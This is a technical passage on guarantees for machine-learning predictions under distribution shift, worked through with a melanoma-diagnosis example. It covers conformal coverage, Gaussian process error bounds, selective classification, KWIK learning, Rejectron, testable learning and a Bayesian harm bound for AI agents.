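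*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that a method can satisfy a long-run guarantee on every data sequence and still be about as accurate as split conformal prediction when the data don't shift, provided the permitted deviation in the error rate shrinks no faster than 1/√*T*. Any stricter requirement makes some loss of accuracy unavoidable. With a constant step size, the deviation shrinks like 1/*T*, and the coverage keeps fluctuating from one prediction to the next. Gui and colleagues achieve the best possible rate by using split conformal prediction and overriding it only when the long-run limit requires it.

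#### Missing feedback

The updates require knowing the true label, or at least whether the set contained it, after every prediction. Two variants relax this requirement. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) handles labels that arrive late, as biopsy results do. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) handles feedback that always shows whether the set contained the true label but reveals the label itself only if it did.

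A hospital may not get even this guarantee, because doctors usually biopsy only suspicious lesions. Suppose they biopsy a lesion only if its set includes "melanoma". The hospital then never records a melanoma with the set {benign} as a miss. If it counts every lesion without a biopsy as a hit, the working error level rises and the sets shrink, so it may overlook even more melanomas. If it skips the update for those lesions, the guarantee covers only biopsied lesions.

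## Guarantees from assumptions about the true function

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about how labels depend on inputs, but under a deployment shift it needs either a limit on the shift or new labels. Other guarantees assume that the function linking inputs to outcomes is restricted in some way. They can hold for inputs from any distribution, even inputs that an adversary picks. The assumption contradicts the third premise of the two-worlds argument, that nothing rules out either world. The function also has to stay the same after deployment, so none of these guarantees covers a hospital whose pathologists adopt a new criterion.

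### A limit on how fast the function changes

Suppose the true melanoma probability changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between inputs. If the nearest training input is 0.1 away and has a probability of 0.3, the probability at the new input can differ from 0.3 by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Other training inputs can narrow this range. One that is 0.3 away with a probability of 0.9 rules out anything below 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.3, which leaves 0.3 to 0.5. The range doesn't depend on how common such inputs are at either hospital. With only the first training input, the range is vacuous at distances of 0.35 or more, because it includes every probability from 0 to 1.

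The limit of 2 has to come from outside the training data, which can show that a limit is too low but not that it is high enough everywhere. For example, two inputs 0.1 apart with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 require a limit of at least 4. Spectral normalization can't justify the limit either, because it restricts how fast the network's output changes, not how fast the true probability does.

A limit small enough to be useful is also hard to believe for photographs. Changing every pixel value by 0.05 moves a 32 by 32 colour image a distance of 2.8, so the limit would have to be about 0.07 to keep the range within 0.2 of the training value. The assumption would then be false if any image that is certainly a melanoma were less than 14 away from one that is certainly benign. A distance of 14 is about a quarter of the distance between a black image and a white one.

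### The kernel version

Gaussian processes have a similar guarantee, with a limit on the function's norm in place of a limit on its rate of change. A kernel defines a family of functions that are weighted sums of kernel bumps, *f*(*x*) = ∑ *c*ᵢ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ), together with the limits of such sums. The norm measures how large and how steep a function in this family is:

‖*f*‖² = ∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ *c*ᵢ *c*ⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

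With the kernel exp(−*d*²/2), a function with a norm of 3 never leaves the range from −3 to 3 and never changes by more than 3 per unit of distance. If the training values contain no noise, then at every input

|true value − Gaussian process mean| ≤ norm × posterior standard deviation

This is because, without noise, the posterior standard deviation at *x* equals the largest possible prediction error there when the true function has a norm of 1. If the norm is 3, the error is at most three times the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 0.1 means an error of at most 0.3.

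For example, a single training point at a distance of 0.1 gives a deviation of 0.1. At a distance of 1, the deviation is 0.8 and the error is at most 2.4. At a distance of 3, the deviation is almost 1, so the error bound is 3, which follows from the norm alone.

This gives the Gaussian process's variance a second meaning. In Bayesian statistics, the variance expresses a belief about which functions are plausible, but here it is part of a worst-case bound for one fixed, unknown function. Control engineers need such a bound to prove that a machine stays within safe limits.

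### Noisy data and the wrong kernel

With noisy training values, the multiplier has to be larger than the norm. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, give the multiplier

β = *B* + *R* · √(ln det(*K* + λ*I*) + 2 ln(1/δ))

where *B* is an upper limit on the norm, *R* limits the size of the noise, *K* is the table of kernel values between training inputs, and λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, here at least 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most β times the posterior standard deviation at every input simultaneously. This probability concerns only the noise in the training data, so the guarantee holds even if someone chooses the new inputs after seeing the trained model.

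The published theorem also allows values of λ below 1, where it can fail. One example has a single training point with a true value of 0, normally distributed noise, λ = 0.01, *B* = 0 and δ = 0.01. Under the theorem, the error at that point should exceed the bound at most 1% of the time, but it does so about 75% of the time. Other versions of the theorem avoid this by dividing *R* by √λ.

Fiedler and colleagues tested their bounds on 50 artificial functions, with 10,000 noisy training sets of 50 points for each. With δ = 0.01, the multiplier was about 4.5, and the band around the mean contained the whole function every time. They then gave the Gaussian process a kernel that assumed the function varied more slowly than it did. With δ = 0.001, the band missed part of the function more often than permitted for 12 of the 50 functions. Assuming that the function varied faster than it did was harmless,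 and they prove that this mistake doesn't invalidate the bound.

The failures appeared with only one of the two methods of generating the artificial functions. With the other, no function violated the bounds more often than permitted, so it is easy to miss this problem in a simulation.

They also prove a version that allows for a wrong kernel. In the same test it never failed, but its band was about 95 wide on average. A function with a norm of 2, like the one they plot, always lies between −2 and 2, so this guarantee was vacuous.

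Even with the right kernel, someone has to supply the norm limit, and Fiedler and colleagues say it can be difficult to find one that is large enough but not excessive. Engineers often pick a multiplier by rule of thumb instead, which voids the guarantee. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) shows how more cautious limits widen the uncertainty bands. In one test, doubling the assumed limits on the norm and the noise widened the best band from 20 to 42 on average, and a band based on a Gaussian process from 1,090 to 2,690.

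More recent work has narrowed such bounds. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) compares methods by a score that combines coverage and width. For bounds computed from the training set alone, its method scored best on five of six datasets and a close second on the sixth.

### What a deterministic method would need

SNGP, whose last layer is a Gaussian process, would need more than a correct kernel for its last layer, because that layer receives representations rather than inputs. The true function *q* would have to satisfy

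*q*(*x*) = *h*(*f*(*x*)), with ‖*h*‖ ≤ *B* for a known *B*

where *f* is the encoder. In other words, the true melanoma probability must depend on the photograph only through its representation.

Feature collapse breaks this condition whenever it merges inputs with different true probabilities. In the toy problem, the encoder merges (1, 0) and (1, 1000), so if *x*₂ affects the diagnosis, no function of the representation can be right for both. Smith and colleagues proved that no map to fewer dimensions is bi-Lipschitz, so the usual encoder design can't rule out such merging. Collapse is harmless if the merged inputs have the same true probability, but establishing that requires knowledge of the true function.

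Near-collapse makes the norm very large. Suppose two lesions have melanoma probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, but their representations are only 0.01 apart. With SNGP's kernel, *h* then needs a norm of at least 0.8/0.01 = 80. An error bound of 0.1 would require a posterior standard deviation of at most 0.00125. If λ is 1, that takes about 640,000 training photographs with the same representation. If the second lesion is of a kind that never occurs in training, no one could tell from the data that the norm has to be this large.

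The theorem also requires a kernel chosen in advance. Fiedler and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly apply if an engineer fits even one setting of the kernel to the data, and training a deep network fits the entire encoder. One could train the encoder on half of the data and fit the Gaussian process to the other half, treating each label as the melanoma probability plus noise with *R* = 0.5. This would meet the kernel requirement, but the norm would still be unknown.

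### Abstaining where the data leave a choice

Another approach is to predict only when the assumption and the data together determine the answer. Suppose each input is a single number, and the label switches once, from 0 to 1, at an unknown threshold. In the training data, the largest input with label 0 is 0.42 and the smallest with label 1 is 0.47. The threshold must lie between them, so only inputs between 0.42 and 0.47 are uncertain. A method that abstains on those inputs never makes a mistake, whatever the distribution of the new inputs.

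This uncertainty doesn't grow with distance from the training data. Under the assumption, an input of 1,000 is certain to have label 1, although it may be far from every training example, while the label of 0.45 is uncertain, although two training examples are close to it. A distance-aware method would abstain at 1,000 instead of at 0.45. But if the label switches back to 0 at 500, the assumption is false and a method that relies on it is confidently wrong at 1,000. Training data between 0 and 1 can't reveal the second switch.

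The share of inputs on which the method abstains does depend on the distribution. With 99 training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap covers about 2% of that range on average. A second hospital whose inputs all fall between 0.42 and 0.47 would get no predictions.

#### Perfect selective classification

El-Yaniv and Wiener generalise this example in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). They assume that some classifier in a known class gives every input its true label. Their method keeps every classifier in the class that labels all the training data correctly, and abstains on a new input unless these classifiers agree. The true classifier is always among them, so the method never mislabels an input it accepts. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no method with the same guarantee can accept more inputs.

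For a class of *N* classifiers and *m* training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

share of inputs accepted ≥ 1 − (*N* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/*m*

if new inputs come from the training distribution. With 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the method accepts at least 93% of inputs. With a million classifiers, guaranteeing 90% takes about 7 million examples. Ordinary learning without abstention needs only about 170 examples to guarantee an error of at most 10% for a class of that size, because its requirement grows with the logarithm of *N*. The much higher price for certainty is unavoidable up to a constant factor.

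For infinite function classes, there may be no useful guarantee even without a shift. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe inputs spread along two arcs that curve towards each other, with a straight line separating the two labels. The region where all consistent lines agree on a label is a polygon with its corners at training points. New points on the arc lie just outside the polygon's sides, so the method abstains on all of them, however many training examples there are. If the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussians, the method accepts a growing share of them as the training set grows.

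The computation is manageable for linear classifiers. The method adds each new input to the training data, once with each label, and checks whether a linear classifier can still classify every example correctly. If it can in both cases, the method abstains. Each prediction takes two searches through the training data rather than one forward pass.

The same rule is useless for a typical deep network. A network flexible enough to memorise its training data can usually also memorise one more photograph with either label, so networks that fit the training data disagree on almost every new photograph, and the method would abstain each time they do. The training data could determine more answers if the class of functions were smaller, but a class that small might not contain the true function.

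One wrong training label can also eliminate the true classifier. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv drop the assumption that some classifier in the class is perfect. Their method aims to match the predictions of the best classifier in the class whenever it doesn't abstain. It abstains on a smaller share of inputs as the training data grow, but finding the classifiers it needs is computationally hard, so their experiments use an approximation.

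### Asking for a label when unsure

The hospital could also get a biopsy whenever the model abstains. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) calls this setting KWIK learning. An adversary chooses the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either makes a prediction or answers "I don't know" and receives a label, which may be noisy. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction must be within ε of the truth, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay within a fixed limit, however long the learner runs.

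If the function is linear and has no noise, the learner has to request at most as many values as there are variables. Suppose it has been given the value 3 for the input (1, 1, 1) and the value 1 for (1, 0, 0). By subtraction, it can predict with certainty that the unseen input (0, 1, 1) has the value 2. It can't work out the value of (0, 0, 1), so it has to request it.

| Class of functions | Limit on "I don't know" answers |
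|---|---|
| *N* functions, no noise | *N* − 1 |
| Linear in *n* variables, no noise | *n* |
| Linear in *n* variables, noisy labels | About *n*³/ε⁴, apart from constants and logarithms |
| One unknown probability | ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) |
| "All of these conditions hold", chosen from *n* conditions | Can be as high as about 2ⁿᐟ² |

If the hospital assumes that all nail lesions have the same melanoma probability (fourth row), it can estimate this probability to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, from 185 biopsies. The last row shows how much harder learning is when no mistakes are allowed. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes on the same class.

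The threshold example has no such limit. If the adversary always chooses the midpoint of the remaining gap, the gap never closes and the learner keeps abstaining. So a method can guarantee that every prediction it makes is correct without guaranteeing that it will ever stop abstaining.

### Using unlabelled data from the second hospital

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) allow a few errors and use unlabelled examples from the new distribution to decide where to abstain. In their setting, PQ learning, the training inputs come from a distribution *P* and the new inputs from any other distribution *Q*. The learner outputs a classifier and a set of inputs to accept. With high probability, both the share of *P* that it rejects and the share of *Q* that it accepts but mislabels must be small.

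Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier *h* on the labelled data.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with *h* on all the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs that are still accepted.
3. If there is one, reject all inputs on which the two disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

If *h* were wrong on many accepted inputs, the true classifier would qualify in step 2, so the algorithm couldn't stop. Rejectron needs the new inputs because otherwise an adversary who finds a single error could repeat it indefinitely. A dense cluster of new inputs looks suspicious even if each input looks ordinary.

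If the class has VC dimension *v*, and there are *n* labelled training inputs and *n* unlabelled new ones, the rejected share of *P* is at most

ε = √(8*v* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/δ)/*n*

and the share of errors on *Q* is at most 2ε. With *v* = 10, *n* = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, these limits are about 10% and 20%. With 10 million examples of each kind, they are 1.2% and 2.3%. For some classes, no algorithm can do better than a constant times √(*v*/*n*). A deep network can have a VC dimension of 10 million or more, and for that value, reducing ε to 10% would take over 200 billion labelled photographs.

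The guarantee allows Rejectron to reject everything from the second hospital if its photographs are unlike those from the first. The rejected share of *Q* is at most the rejected share of *P* plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which can be 1. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that most accepted predictions are right. If Rejectron rejects 98% of the new photographs and mislabels the rest, its errors are still only 2% of all the new photographs.

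In each of up to 1/ε rounds, step 2 requires finding the classifier with the fewest errors on an artificial dataset. Ordinary network training is not guaranteed to find it. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the true function is only approximately in the class. If the best classifier has an error of η on both distributions, no method can guarantee fewer errors and rejections than a constant times √η. For η = 1%, √η is 10%.

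In one experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues used training data that contained only lower-case handwritten letters and new data that also contained capitals. A variant of Rejectron was highly accurate on the letters it accepted and rejected mostly capitals. The researchers warn against using the method where it would mainly reject people from a group missing from the training data. For example, a dermatology classifier trained on light skin might reject mostly patients with dark skin. They recommend collecting more diverse data in such cases.

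### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, look for guarantees that a computer can establish in reasonable time. Instead of rejecting individual inputs, their learner uses unlabelled data to accept or reject the new distribution as a whole. The definition has two parts, each of which must hold with high probability:

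- If the learner accepts, its classifier has an error of at most ε on the new distribution.
- If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

In the threshold example, the learner could count how many new inputs fall between 0.42 and 0.47. If 1% do, any threshold in the gap gives an error of at most 1%. For more complicated classes, Klivans and colleagues average products of up to *k* features over the new data and compare these averages with the values expected from the training distribution. If they match closely enough, a polynomial fitted to the training data has a similar error on the new data.

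The table gives the running time for inputs with *p* features. A linear threshold function divides the inputs with a flat boundary.

| True function | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear threshold, boundary through the origin | Any of a family that includes the normal distribution | Polynomial in *p*/ε |
| Any linear threshold, no label errors | Normal distribution | About *p* to the power log(1/ε) |
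| Any linear threshold, label errors allowed | Normal distribution | About *p* to the power 1/ε² |
| Decision tree with *s* nodes | Random yes-or-no features | About *p* to the power log(*s*/ε) |
| Convex region | Normal distribution | Exponential in *p* |

The exponential time for convex regions is unavoidable, although much faster algorithms exist when there is no shift. If no classifier in the class fits both distributions perfectly, the achievable error is a constant times the lowest joint error, the quantity that a hospital can't measure in domain adaptation. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this dependence on the lowest joint error.

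These results also assume that the training inputs follow a simple known distribution, which photographs don't. And the test can reject a new distribution even if the classifier would work well on it, so the second hospital learns little from a rejection except that its data look different.

### Weighing theories by their plausibility

Bayesian bounds require only that the truth has some prior probability, which is a weaker assumption than a small class. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, want to block an AI system's actions when they are too likely to cause harm. They assign prior probabilities to a list of theories about the world and update them with Bayes' rule as data arrive. Averaging the theories' predictions can be dangerous if the other theories outweigh the true one, so their bound uses the most pessimistic theory that is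 still plausible.

To find the plausible ones, they rank the theories by current probability. A theory stays in the set if it has at least a share α of the total probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are four theories:

| Theory | Current probability | Probability of harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.90 |

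The average prediction is 0.05. With α = 0.05, theory C stays because 0.09/0.99 is about 0.09, which is above α, and theory D drops out because 0.01/1 is below α. The bound on the probability of harm is then 0.30. With α = 0.005, D also stays and the bound is 0.90.

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set forever, so its predicted probability of harm never exceeds the bound. The proof uses the fact that when the true theory generates the data, there is at least a 1 − δ probability that its current probability never falls below δ times its prior. The data don't have to be independent, and their distribution may change over time.

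The theories that all nail lesions are melanomas and that all are benign predict the same training data, so the data are not evidence for either over the other. If both have a substantial prior probability, both stay in the set, and the upper bound on the melanoma probability is 1. This bound is safe but uninformative, as it must be by the two-worlds argument.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown rewards, and a reward above a threshold ends the game in an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a guarantee with δ = 0.05 requires α below 0.00005. The safeguard prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action when α was close to 0, while at values close to 1 it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed about as well as averaging the theories.

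In this game, a computer can list every theory, and the true one is certain to be among them. For a deep network, Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute the probabilities efficiently and how to correct for the errors of a network that estimates them. If the true theory isn't on the list, and the data are independent draws from one distribution, the probability can concentrate on the theories that best fit the data. Those theories may still be wrong about inputs not in the data.

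### Is the true function in the class?

Each of these guarantees requires the true function to have a bounded slope or norm, belong to a known class, or have a known minimum prior probability. In the experiments on Gaussian process bounds by Fiedler and colleagues and in the game with explosions, the researchers generated the truth from the family that the method assumed, or deliberately from a different one, so they knew whether the assumption held. A hospital using such a method would not know this.

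For photographs, a strict version of the premise is probably false, because perfect selective classification assumes that a photograph determines its label, which isn't true of borderline lesions. A version that allows for noise requires the probability of melanoma given the photograph to belong to a known class of functions. This is plausible if the class is enormous, such as all functions that a large network can represent, but then the abstention rules reject almost everything or need impossible amounts of data.

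None of these papers verifies the premise for a deep network on a real task. The positive results with practical algorithms mostly concern linear functions, decision trees and kernels chosen in advance. Labelled data could refute the premise, for instance by showing that two nearly identical representations have very different frequencies of melanoma. But the data can't confirm it for inputs outside the sample, which are the inputs the hospital wanted the guarantee for.

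The premise is easier to defend when scientists understand how the outcome arises. Fiedler and colleagues apply their bounds to a simulated weight on a spring with an unknown friction force. An engineer may know from physics how strong friction can be and how abruptly it can change with speed. This knowledge must still be converted into a limit on the norm, and Fiedler and colleagues leave a general method for doing that to future work. There is no comparable theory for the melanoma probability as a function of 640 learned features.
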